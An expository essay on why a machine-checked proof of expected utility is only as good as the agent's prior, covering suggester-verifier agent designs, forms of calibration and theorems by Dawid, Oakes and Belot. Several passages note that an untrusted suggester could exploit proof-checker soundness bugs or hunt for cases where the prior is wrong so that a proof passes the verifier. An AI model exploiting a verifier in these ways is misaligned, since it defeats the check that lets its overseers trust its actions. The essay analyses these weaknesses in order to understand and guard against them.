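# Calibration of the prior: what links a proved expected utility to real outcomes

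## What the proof establishes and what it takes from the prior

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Each possible outcome of an act gets a utility, a number for how good it would be, and a probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. The act's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The theory's slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For example, a walker might be deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying it is a mild nuisance and has utility 0.8 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The walker takes the umbrella because 0.8 is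 higher than 0.7.

Some designs for artificial agents require a formal, machine-checkable proof that a new action's expected utility is high enough before the agent departs from a safe default. A checked proof is almost certainly correct, but expected utility is an average weighted by the agent's own probabilities, and the proof can be correct even if those probabilities are wrong. In the umbrella example, if it actually rains on only one such day in ten, the walker calculated correctly but should have left the umbrella at home.

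An agent's prior is the probability distribution it starts with over the ways the world might be. Evidence then changes those probabilities. Suppose you hold one of two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and your prior gives each a probability of 1/2. You toss the coin and see heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair one does so only half the time, so the probability that you hold the two-headed coin rises to 2/3. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* pairs it with coherence, the requirement that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1.

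Coherence is easy to achieve, though. A forecaster in a desert who announces 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain every morning breaks no law of probability and almost never sees rain. This forecaster lacks calibration, which requires that of all the events given probability p, a fraction p happen. On a hundred days with a 30% forecast, rain should fall on about thirty. Calibration comes in several strengths, and some are too weak for a proved bound, but this plain version is enough to show where the problem starts.

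### The suggester and the verifier

The argument for using proofs is that the stakes are high. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that engineers already use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent about to rewrite itself into something more intelligent might need the same kind of confidence. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent design that would provide it. The agent makes one observation and takes one action, in four steps.

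1. The agent receives an observation, *o*. A simple fallback policy fixes a default action *f* for that observation. "Do nothing" is their own example of a fallback, on the ground that it is at least unlikely to destroy the world.
2. The suggester, a capable program that the builders do not fully trust, reads *o*. It returns either an error or an action *a* together with a formal proof.
3. The proof has to end in one particular sentence: EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*). Here EU(*o*, *a*) stands for the expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, of taking *a* after observing *o*. The proof must stay within a fixed theory *T*, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.
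4. The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes *a*. If it is invalid, or if no proof arrives, the agent takes *f*.

The argument that this is safe has two cases. If the agent takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it takes *a*, then *T* proves that *a* is at least as good. Anyone who believes the theorems of *T* should therefore believe that the agent never does worse than the fallback, as measured by EU, whatever the suggester proposes.

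Suppose the design controls a valve in a chemical plant. The fallback is to leave the valve shut, which gives a certain utility of 0.95. The suggester proposes opening it, which gives 1 if the pipes hold and 0 if one bursts. After the observation, the probability of a burst is 0.001 under the prior. The proof takes three lines: opening has expected utility 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999 by definition, staying shut has 0.95 by definition, and 0.999 ≥ 0.95. The verifier finds no fault, and the valve opens with a proved expected utility of 0.999.

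All the engineering in this example went into the number 0.001, and that number was in place before the suggester wrote a line. Fallenstein and Soares are open about it. Their function EU, they write, "contains essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". They leave it as a single symbol, but the textbook way to unpack it is as a sum over possible worlds *w*:

EU(*o*, *a*) = Σ P(*w* | *o*) × U(*w*, *a*)

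P(*w* | *o*) is the prior's probability for world *w* after updating on the observation, and U(*w*, *a*) is the utility of doing *a* if *w* is the actual world. The agent never has to evaluate this sum, and only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory from which the suggester can argue. The verifier only checks whether each line of the proof follows from the definition, the axioms and the lines above. It would reject a proof it had accepted if the 0.001 in the definition were changed to 0.10, but it would still accept that proof if the pipes rusted for twenty years and the definition stayed the same.

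Fallenstein and Soares were aware of this limitation. They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, so they represent uncertainty with a distribution over environments. They were interested in proofs about the source code of the agent's successors, a task to which logic is well suited. Their research agenda also lists as an open question which distribution over world models should be used to evaluate an agent.

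The place of the prior is easier to see in an earlier, related design, the Gödel machine. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof search, once it has proved that rewriting now has higher utility than continuing to search. He called the sentence to be proved a target theorem, and Fallenstein and Soares adopted the term. In their vocabulary, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to turn itself into another suggester-verifier agent.

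Schmidhuber listed the axioms that such a machine starts with, which cover its hardware, rewards, environment, initial state and utility function, as well as the rules of probability. The environment axioms include the prior, which he wrote as μ. It might express only that the environment follows some unknown but computable distribution, or it might be more specific, such as his Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. Whichever prior the builders choose, the utility function takes its expectations under μ. His main theorem is that any rewrite the machine proves worthwhile is better than waiting for another one. The theorem assumes that the formal system is consistent, but it does not need to assume that μ fits the world, because "better" means better under μ.

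Both designs predate any capable suggester. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes the same arrangement, with an untrusted proposer in front of a small trusted gate, and points to language models as proposers that can now supply both modifications and their proofs.

### Trusting the proof system, trusting the prior

Anyone who relies on such an agent has to trust both the proof system and the prior, and either can fail even when the other does not.

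The proof system's theory *T* must be sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. Without soundness, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out, a proof in *T* does not in general show that its conclusion is true. *T* cannot prove its own soundness, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove even its own consistency. Much of Fallenstein and Soares's paper deals with what this limit means for an agent that wants to justify building a successor like itself.

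The program that checks the proof must also be free of bugs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, relies on a small core program called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a soundness bug in the kernel as one that someone can exploit to get a kernel-certified proof of the proposition False, from which every other statement follows. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of such a bug, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2, which fixed the bug, say that a malicious program could have used it to get any theorem past the kernel. In September version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, all of which an OpenAI researcher had reported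 with the help of the company's internal models. According to the Lean (2026) notes for that version, exploiting these bugs takes deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, which is what a suggester is.

Still, engineers know how to work on this problem. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build two separate checkers for most kinds of certificate, each with its own machine-checked proof of correctness, so that a false certificate has to get past both. The project also found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Philipp's system freezes each specification after review so that the agents working to it cannot quietly weaken it, but freezing does not correct a specification that is already wrong. The prior is part of the specification, so even two perfect checkers would pass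 the valve proof.

Assume from here on, then, that the proof system is sound and the checker has no bugs. The open question is the prior.

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example of valid proofs about a wrong model. The system it describes plays puzzle games whose rules it does not know, writes down the rules it infers, and proves theorems about them in Lean. For one test, the researchers made two levels unwinnable by setting the action limit just below the minimum needed to win, and the system had to prove a lower bound on that minimum. Lean's kernel accepted the proofs in all six runs. The bound matched the true minimum in four runs, but in the other two it was too high because the inferred rules were wrong. The system's verdict of "unwinnable" was still correct in those two runs, but only because the levels really were unwinnable. After learning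 only that a win with fewer actions than its bound existed, the system revised its rules and proved the right bound in those runs too.

Pan and colleagues also state that an impossibility proof carries over from the model to the real game only if the model reproduces, step by step, every optimal winning sequence of the game. Because this condition relates the model to the game, a theorem about the model alone cannot establish it. Calibration is the corresponding condition for a proved expected utility, linking the prior to real outcomes.

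But the games are the easy case, because their rules are deterministic and a single win that beats the bound refutes it. No observation can refute a burst probability of 0.001 in this way. If a pipe bursts the first time the valve opens, an event of probability 0.001 has occurred, which the axioms allow. Schmidhuber mentioned as a convenience that predictions the machine proves with probability below 1 need not cause a contradiction when the observations go against them. This is awkward for someone judging the bound, because the theorem stays valid however many bursts occur. A suggester with a free choice of proposals might even search for places where the prior is wrong.

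### What the wrong prior costs

In the valve example, suppose that pipes burst in a fraction *r* of a long run of similar openings, regardless of the probability the prior assigns. Opening the valve is then actually worth 1 − *r* on average, which equals the fallback's value of 0.95 when *r* = 0.05. The break-even probability, the true chance of failure at which the proposed action is no better than the fallback, is therefore 0.05. In general, if success is worth *G*, failure *B* and the fallback *F*, the break-even probability is (*G* − *F*) / (*G* − *B*).

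| True chance of a burst | Real expected utility of opening | Compared with staying shut (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | better by 0.049 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | better by 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | equal |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | worse by 0.05 |

The proof is valid in every row. In the last row, a thousand openings cause about a hundred bursts, compared with the one expected under the prior, and the agent would have done better never to open the valve.

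In the row for 0.02, the prior is wrong by a factor of twenty, but opening the valve is still the right decision. How much an error in the prior matters depends on which statement the suggester had to prove. Fallenstein and Soares ask for a proof that opening is at least as good as staying shut, which remains true of the real pipes until the prior understates the chance of a burst by a factor of fifty. A numerical bound, that opening is worth at least 0.999, is false as soon as the true chance of a burst is above 0.001. A rough prior is therefore good enough for deciding whether to open the valve, but not for using 0.999 in a further calculation.

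The slack also shrinks as the accident gets worse. Suppose a burst is worth −9 instead of 0 and everything else stays the same. Under the prior, opening still has expected utility 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−9) = 0.99, so the proof that opening beats staying shut still holds. But the break-even probability is now 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, only five times the prior's figure. Fallenstein and Soares keep utilities between 0 and 1; rescaling to that range gives staying shut a utility of 0.995 and leaves the break-even probability the same. To rely on the proof, the plant's owner now has to know whether pipes burst more or less often than once in two hundred openings.

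## Which kind of calibration makes a proved value match real outcomes

### How far off the prior can be

With only two outcomes, burst or no burst, the plant's owner can tell from one number whether to rely on the proof. When an action has many possible outcomes, the prior can be wrong about several of them at once, and total variation distance measures the overall error. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the prior gives a good, a middling and a bad outcome probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the largest gap is 0.1, for example on the event that the outcome is good. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) uses an equivalent formula, half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities, which here is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1.

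If utilities lie between 0 and 1, an action's proved and true expected utilities differ by at most this distance. To see why, write P for the prior's distribution over the action's outcomes, Q for the true distribution and u(*x*) for the utility of outcome *x*. Then

Σ P(*x*) u(*x*) − Σ Q(*x*) u(*x*) = Σ (P(*x*) − Q(*x*)) u(*x*)

The sum on the right is largest when u is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total excess of P over Q, which is the total variation distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound on the error in the other direction. The actual error is often smaller than this bound. For example, if the good outcome above is worth 1 and the bad one 0.5, the prior overstates the action's value by only 0.05.

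Suppose a proof shows that an action beats the fallback by a margin *m*. The action may be worth less than its proved value, and the fallback may be worth more. The action is still at least as good if these two errors add up to no more than *m*, so it is enough that each is at most *m*/2. In the valve example, the utility of keeping the valve shut is certain, so the error in the value of opening it can be as large as the full margin, 0.999 − 0.95 = 0.049. If the assigned burst probability is 0.001 and the true chance is *r*, that error is *r* − 0.001, so opening is still at least as good up to *r* = 0.05, the break-even probability.

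Q is the weak point of this derivation. On any given morning these pipes will either burst or not, and someone who knew every crack in the metal would give a probability of 0 or 1. Saying that the true chance is 0.02 already places this opening in a class of similar ones, of which one in fifty fails. So it makes sense to ask directly what has to hold over many decisions.

### Averages over many decisions

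Take a long run of decisions in which a proof passes the verifier. For each one, let A be the action, V its proved expected utility and U the utility that actually follows. The proved values are calibrated, conditional on the value and the action, if

E[U | V = *v*, A = *a*] = *v* for every value *v* and action *a*.

Among all the openings with a proved value of 0.99, for instance, the average utility has to be 0.99. It follows in one line that average realised utility equals average proved value:

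E[U] = E[ E[U | V, A] ] = E[V]

The first step uses the law of iterated expectations, by which the overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The second step uses the calibration condition to replace each group's average with its proved value, *v*. If 600 openings have a proved value of 0.999 and 400 have one of 0.96, the thousand openings will average 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.9834. If the proofs give only lower bounds, each group's average has to be at least its bound *v*, and the overall average is then at least the average bound.

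The condition has to include the action because proved values can be right on average across actions but wrong for each one. Suppose the agent opens the valve and flushes the pipes equally often, always with a proved value of 0.97. Flushing actually averages 1.00 and opening averages 0.94. The proved value is right on average, but the agent would do better never to open the valve, since keeping it shut gives 0.95. If the fallback's value is itself uncertain, it has to be calibrated too, specifically for the occasions when the agent did something else and nobody saw what the fallback would have achieved.

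The closest published condition is utility calibration, from *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025). It requires predicted and realised utility to agree on average within every interval of predicted utility, such as 0.99 to 1. Intervals are practical because a suggester may never prove exactly the same number twice. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) allows the utility to include the agent's rule for picking an action. The error measure has a weakness here because it weights the gap in each interval by how often predictions fall there. If only 1% of proved values are above 0.999, those values could be wrong by any amount even when the measured error is at most 0.01.

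### What weaker conditions let through

Several other conditions require less, or something different. The table shows three invented priors, each covering a thousand mornings at the plant. The fourth column is the number of mornings on which opening the valve would burst a pipe.

| Prior | Chance of a burst under the prior | Mornings | Mornings with a burst | Proved value of opening | Real value of opening |
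|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 500 | 45 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| A | 0.09 | 500 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.002 | 500 | 9 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| B | 0.018 | 500 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| C | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.041 | 500 | 40 | 0.959 | 0.92 |

Prior A is calibrated on average, which is the weakest condition. Its probabilities add up to 50 bursts, and 50 occur. This doesn't help the agent, because it opens the valve only when it can prove a value above 0.95, and on those mornings opening is actually worth 0.91. On the mornings when it should open the valve, it leaves it shut.

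Prior B satisfies decision calibration for this plant. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. The forecaster chooses a set of loss functions and a set of rules for turning forecasts into actions. For every combination of the two, the average loss computed from the forecasts must equal the average real loss. With prior B the agent opens every morning, and its proved and real utility both average 0.99 because the errors on the two kinds of morning cancel. If a burst is worth −9, the break-even probability falls to 0.005, and the agent opens only on mornings when prior B gives a burst probability of 0.002. The errors then no longer cancel, and on those mornings the agent's proved utility is 0.98 but its real utility averages 0.82.

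A related approach is to make forecasts unbiased over chosen events, meaning that the average forecast matches the observed frequency on the days in each event. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, define these events by the action a given decision-maker would take in response to the forecast. With the right collection of events, no one who trusts the forecasts can gain much by consistently replacing one action with another, whatever their utilities, even if the forecasts are not fully calibrated. This guarantee covers the comparison with the fallback, because one such replacement is "stay shut whenever you would have opened", but it does not ensure that each stated value is right.

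Prior C satisfies U-calibration, which Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) proposed in *U-Calibration* for forecasters who do not know their users' utilities. It compares the forecaster with one who announces the overall frequency of the event every day. U-calibration error is the most that the forecaster can lose relative to this constant forecast under any bounded scoring rule, and a low error is necessary and sufficient for every user to do about as well as with the constant forecast. With prior C, no user does worse than with the constant forecast. That forecast is 0.04, so an agent relying on it would open the valve every morning, as the agent with prior C does, and both average 0.96. But on half the mornings the verifier accepts a proof that the action's expected utility is 0.959 when it is really 0.92, less than the fallback's. U-calibration is attractive because it is easier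 to achieve than ordinary calibration. Even against an adversary who picks the outcomes, a forecaster can keep U-calibration error over *T* days to the order of √*T*, which is impossible for ordinary calibration error.

All three priors fail plain calibration, which is conditional on the forecast. If a prior passes it, average proved values are right for every utility function. Zhao and colleagues prove that the version for many outcomes, which conditions on the whole forecast distribution, is equivalent to decision calibration for all loss functions. The amount of data needed to achieve it grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and a prior over ways the world might be has a great many outcomes. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to polynomial growth by limiting the number of actions a decision-maker chooses between. This limit suits a doctor with four treatments better than an agent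 whose suggester may propose anything. Utility calibration avoids part of the problem because it checks only the utility, which is a single number, instead of the whole distribution.

### Acting on forecasts as if they were correct

Calibration conditional on the forecast also justifies acting as if the forecast were the true probability. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, state the theorem for an event that either happens or doesn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, this rule does at least as well, on average, as any other rule for turning forecasts into actions. Conversely, if this holds for every decision task, the forecasts are calibrated. Calibration makes the rule optimal because any rule based only on the forecast has to choose the same action on all the days with forecast *v*. The event happens on a fraction *v* of those days, so the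 best action is the one that suits probability *v*.

The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and on whether the event happens, and that the decision-maker has no information besides the forecast. An operator who can see frost on the pipes may do better by overruling a calibrated forecast.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees of calibration: "no surprises", meaning that the average loss is what the forecasts imply, and "no regrets", meaning that no other use of the forecasts would have done better. A proved value needs the first guarantee. If the valve's openings have proved values of at least 0.95 and there are no surprises, their real outcomes average at least 0.95, and the owner has no reason to wish the valve had stayed shut.

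The usual measure of how far forecasts are off is expected calibration error, the average gap between a forecast and the frequency of the event on days with that forecast. Gopalan and Hu prove that it equals the total variation distance between the real distribution of forecasts paired with outcomes and the distribution that would hold if every forecast were correct, so the bound from the start of this section applies. For any agent that acts on the forecasts and has utilities between 0 and 1, average predicted and average realised utility differ by at most the expected calibration error. For prior A, the error is 0.08. Over all thousand mornings, including those when the valve stays shut, the agent expects 0.97 on average and gets 0.93, a difference of 0.04.

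Hu and Wu introduced a measure of regret called calibration decision loss in 2024. It is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecasts, compared with making the best possible use of them. Gopalan and Hu show that it lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error, and that both extremes occur. Suppose an event happens 55% of the time and the forecast is always 50%. Someone who has to guess whether it will happen, and guesses no when the forecast is even, is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10 from an error of 0.05. But if the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range and each is 0.05 too high, nobody loses more than about 0.0026. An error causes a loss only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of someone's break-even probability, and here few forecasts are close enough to any given break-even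 probability for that to happen. The decisions are nearly optimal even though every stated probability is wrong by 0.05, so a small decision loss is not evidence that a proved value is accurate.

It is also hard to measure. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No forecast repeats in a finite record, so in hindsight some rule maps each forecast to exactly what happened that day. The measured loss is then at least 1/9, however long the record, although the true loss is zero. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit the regret of everyone who takes forecasts at face value and go to zero as a calibrated forecaster's record grows. They get around this result by having users round the forecasts before acting, so that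 each rounded forecast comes up many times. Gopalan and colleagues instead restrict the alternative rules, for example to those that never reverse the order of two forecasts.

Proved values are easier to check. For events that either happen or don't, Gopalan and colleagues report that checking intervals of forecasts is enough to find surprises efficiently from a finite record. Rounding also works here, because a proof that opening is worth at least 0.9987 is also a proof that it is worth at least 0.99. If a verifier rounds every bound down to a coarse grid, its owner can group cases with the same bound, and the groups will be large enough to compare with what happened.

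An agent that expects some miscalibration can allow for it when it decides. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, look for the decision threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. In their medical example, which has the same numbers as the valve, treatment is worthwhile above a 5% risk because its benefit to someone who needs it is 19 times its harm to someone who doesn't. At the plant, suppose the forecast chance of a burst is 0.04 but might be off by 0.07, so that the true chance is between 0 and 0.11. Opening the valve could then be worse than keeping it shut by up to 0.06, while keeping it shut could forgo at most 0.05. The valve should therefore stay shut, although a calibrated forecast of 0.04 would have justified opening it.

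### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose pipes burst on 10 mornings in 1,000, all of them among the 20 mornings with frost. A prior that gives a burst probability 0.01 every morning is perfectly calibrated. With this prior, the agent opens the valve every day with a proved value of 0.99 and averages 0.99. A prior that takes account of frost gives a burst probability 0.5 on frosty mornings and 0 on the rest. The agent then keeps the valve shut on frosty mornings and averages (980 × 1 + 20 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.999. With either prior, the proved values match real outcomes on average, so checking for this match would not tell the owner which prior the agent has. But with the constant prior, the verifier accepts a proof of 0.99 on a frosty morning, when opening the valve is worth 0.5.

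Simeone makes the same point with a predictor that ignores its observations. Even a calibrated predictor guarantees the best decisions only on average, which can be a serious limitation. Gopalan and Hu describe multicalibration as a remedy. It requires calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups, so it would expose the error on frosty mornings if they were one of those subgroups.

These conditions also guarantee nothing about a single case, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly warn against reading decision calibration that way. This limit hardly matters for most uses of forecasts, because similar decisions come up again and again, but it matters a good deal for an agent whose designers want proofs because some of its actions are irreversible.

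### Finite sets and one-off decisions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, addresses this problem by asking what probabilities are good for if the world is only a finite list of events. On this account, a set of predictions is calibrated if they add up to the number of predicted events that occur. Predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 are calibrated if exactly one of the three events happens. The predictions need not be equal, and the account has no underlying true distribution.

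Expected utilities match real outcomes when predictions are calibrated on groups of decisions with equal stakes. Suppose decisions are grouped by the utility received if the event happens, and separately by the utility received if it doesn't. If the predictions are calibrated on every group, the agent knows how many times it will receive each utility, though not on which occasions. Multiplying each utility by its count and adding the results gives the total utility, which equals the sum of the expected utilities. For example, suppose each of a thousand valve openings has utility 0 if a pipe bursts and 1 if it doesn't. If the burst probabilities add up to 7 and 7 pipes burst, the total is 993 whichever pipes they were. So if the predictions for two policies both meet the condition, the policy with the higher total expected utility brings the higher total utility. Höltgen thus derives the rule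 of maximising expected utility, which decision theorists usually assume, for agents who care about the total and whose predictions are calibrated on groups with equal stakes.

The condition becomes more demanding as the agent compares more policies. In an earlier version of the paper, *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024), someone decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. Rain without an umbrella means a loss of 3 and carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 1, so the best threshold for carrying it is a 25% chance of rain. Ordinary calibration of the forecasts is enough to compare thresholds. But over *d* days there are 2^*d* possible sequences of decisions, and comparing all of them would require forecasts that are always 0 or 1 and always right. This is a concern for any suggester that searches through a great many proposals.

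Höltgen uses a sampling argument to explain why predictions that were calibrated in the past should stay calibrated. Most large samples resemble the population they come from. If a method's predictions are off by 0.2 on average over a population, at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 will show an error below 0.05. The argument works only if future cases come from the same population as the past ones.

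A burst probability of 0.001 can't be calibrated on a single decision, because the number of bursts will be 0 or 1, not 0.001. Höltgen accepts that a single prediction has little meaning on its own, and holds that the policy behind a decision needs justifying instead. The policy can cover quite different kinds of decisions, since predictions from several calibrated methods remain calibrated when pooled. A one-time opening can be grouped with a bridge inspection and a medical operation, provided the stakes are similar.

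I find this convincing for ordinary stakes only.

Suppose the owner pools the opening with 999 other decisions, each of which risks at most 1 unit of utility, while a failed opening would lose 10,000. Even if the predictions for the other 999 are perfect, the opening adds an expected loss of 10 to the total, and its real loss will be either 0 or 10,000. No other decision has stakes like these, so the group on which calibration has to hold still contains only the opening.

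Höltgen concedes that calibration cannot be expected for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, and suggests being more risk-averse in them than in everyday matters. One way to express this caution is to replace each probability with an interval and require only that the number of events that occur lie between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. But for a single event, the only interval certain to meet this requirement is the one from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out.

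The remaining option is to widen the group beyond one agent. Höltgen cites Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1878 that reasoning from probabilities over a limited number of trials requires the reasoner's interests to extend to the whole community. If a thousand plants each open such a valve once, and the prior's 0.001 is calibrated across them, one of them will have a burst. That is useful to an insurer or regulator responsible for all thousand, but the owner of a single plant can't tell from it whether the burst will be theirs.

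## Why a prior cannot certify its own calibration

An insurer covering a thousand plants needs the prior to be calibrated across all of them, and might ask the suggester to prove that it is. The suggester could do so, because a theorem from 1982 supplies a proof for any prior. But the proof is worthless to the insurer, because the verifier would also accept it for a prior that is badly wrong about the pipes.

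### Dawid's theorem

The statistician A. P. Dawid proved the theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster starts with a prior Π over everything that might ever be observed. Each evening the forecaster conditions Π on the record so far and announces the resulting probability of rain tomorrow. A critic picks test days by any rule that selects each day before its weather is known. The rule may use past weather and the forecast itself, so "every day with a forecast between 0.29 and 0.31" is allowed. After *n* test days, let *p* be the fraction on which it rained and *f* the average forecast for those days. The theorem is that, with probability one under Π, *p* − *f* tends to zero as *n* grows without limit.

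In the proof, a day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. The expected error under Π, given everything that came before, is zero because the forecast is Π's own conditional probability of rain. The error's variance is at most 1/4. Dawid divides the error on the *n*th test day by *n* and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.41, so the sum converges by the martingale convergence theorem. The average error then goes to zero by Kronecker's lemma.

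Every expectation in this argument is an expectation under Π, and no fact about the weather enters it.

Dawid notes that the argument also works for quantities other than 0 and 1 if their variance is bounded, as it is for utilities between 0 and 1. If the test cases are the occasions on which the verifier accepts a proof of an action's expected utility, the prior gives probability one to the average realised utility converging to the average proved value, which is the match the insurer wanted. But a prior on which each opening independently bursts a pipe with probability 0.001 gives probability one to a long-run burst rate of 0.001. If its builders had entered 0.10 instead, it would give probability one to a rate of 0.10. The same proof establishes both results, though at most one of the rates is that of the real pipes.

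Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster announces a median for each day's maximum temperature, and over 100 days the temperature exceeds the median 80 times. Under Π, the temperature exceeds each day's median independently with probability 1/2, so the chance of 80 or more such days is about one in two billion. The forecaster must still give probability 1/2 to tomorrow's temperature exceeding tomorrow's median. That median already reflects everything Π allows the forecaster to learn from the record, and correcting it further for past errors would be incoherent. Dawid concluded that forecasters should hold their distributions tentatively and replace them when the record shows poor calibration, even though replacing them is incoherent. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that anyone who had really specified such a distribution would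 already have decided how to respond to every possible record, which he thought no human could do.

Dawid saw no dilemma for a constructed system, because the people who run it can modify or discard it. An agent's builders can likewise modify or discard its prior, but an agent that only conditions that prior cannot.

The theorem is still useful as a sanity check, as Dawid later described it in *On Individual Risk* (2014). If calibration fails, something has happened that the forecaster gave probability zero, which discredits the forecasts. Passing proves much less, because an uninformative forecast can also pass, like the constant burst probability of 0.01 that ignored the frost. Dawid therefore strengthened the test to cover every selection of days that a program could make from the forecaster's information. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) showed that any two sets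 of forecasts that meet such a standard must agree in the long run. Forecasts that meet it are therefore in effect the correct ones for that information, but there is no guarantee that any forecasts do.

### The opponent who makes it snow

Dawid ended the 1982 paper by asking whether some coherent prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, which would justify its certainty that it is calibrated. He thought this doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such prior exists. Oakes let the true chance of rain depend on the forecast but never equal it. For example, it rains with probability 0.8 after a forecast of 0.3, and with probability 0.3 after a forecast of 0.7. On the days with any given forecast, the frequency of rain then approaches a number different from the forecast.

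*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a simpler opponent that needs no randomness. The opponent looks at each day's forecast and makes it snow if and only if the forecast probability of snow is below one half. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior over the chance of snow, and treats the days as independent given that chance, announces (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *r* snowy days out of *n*.

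| Day | Snowy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | no snow |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | snow |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | no snow |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | snow |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | no snow |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | snow |

The pattern goes on forever. It snows on half of all days and the average forecast approaches 1/2, so the forecasts are right on average in the long run. But it never snows when the forecast is 1/2, and it always snows when the forecast is lower.

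The same thing happens to every forecasting system if snow falls on exactly the days when its forecast is below one half. On those days the outcome exceeds the forecast by more than 0.5, and on the other days the forecast exceeds the outcome by at least 0.5. At least one of these groups of days is infinite, and the average error in that group cannot go to zero. Belot calls a system high-low calibrated if the average error goes to zero in both groups (a finite group passes automatically). Almost any interesting kind of calibration implies high-low calibration.

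The weather can defeat a forecaster without reacting to the forecasts. The forecasting rule determines which sequence defeats it, and strictly alternating weather would defeat the forecaster in the table even if the alternation had a purely meteorological cause. Such a sequence may or may not turn up by accident, but an untrusted suggester would have the means to look for one.

### How common the failures are

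Schervish showed in 1985, as Belot recounts, that every forecasting system fails to be high-low calibrated on uncountably many sequences, not just one. To see this, let the opponent choose the weather on every day except days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The weather on these excepted days can be anything, which gives uncountably many sequences, and the days are too sparse to correct the averages. Schervish also showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecasting system fails, and concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability."

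Dawid answered that an uncountable set can still be negligible. The set of sequences that defeat all computable systems is negligible in the sense that any computable Bayesian forecaster gives it probability zero.

Belot's paper undercuts this answer by using a different notion of size, taken from topology. The paper applies it to sets of infinite sequences of snowy and snowless days. Such a set is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible, and they call a property typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set. Belot proved that, for any forecasting system, failure of high-low calibration is typical.

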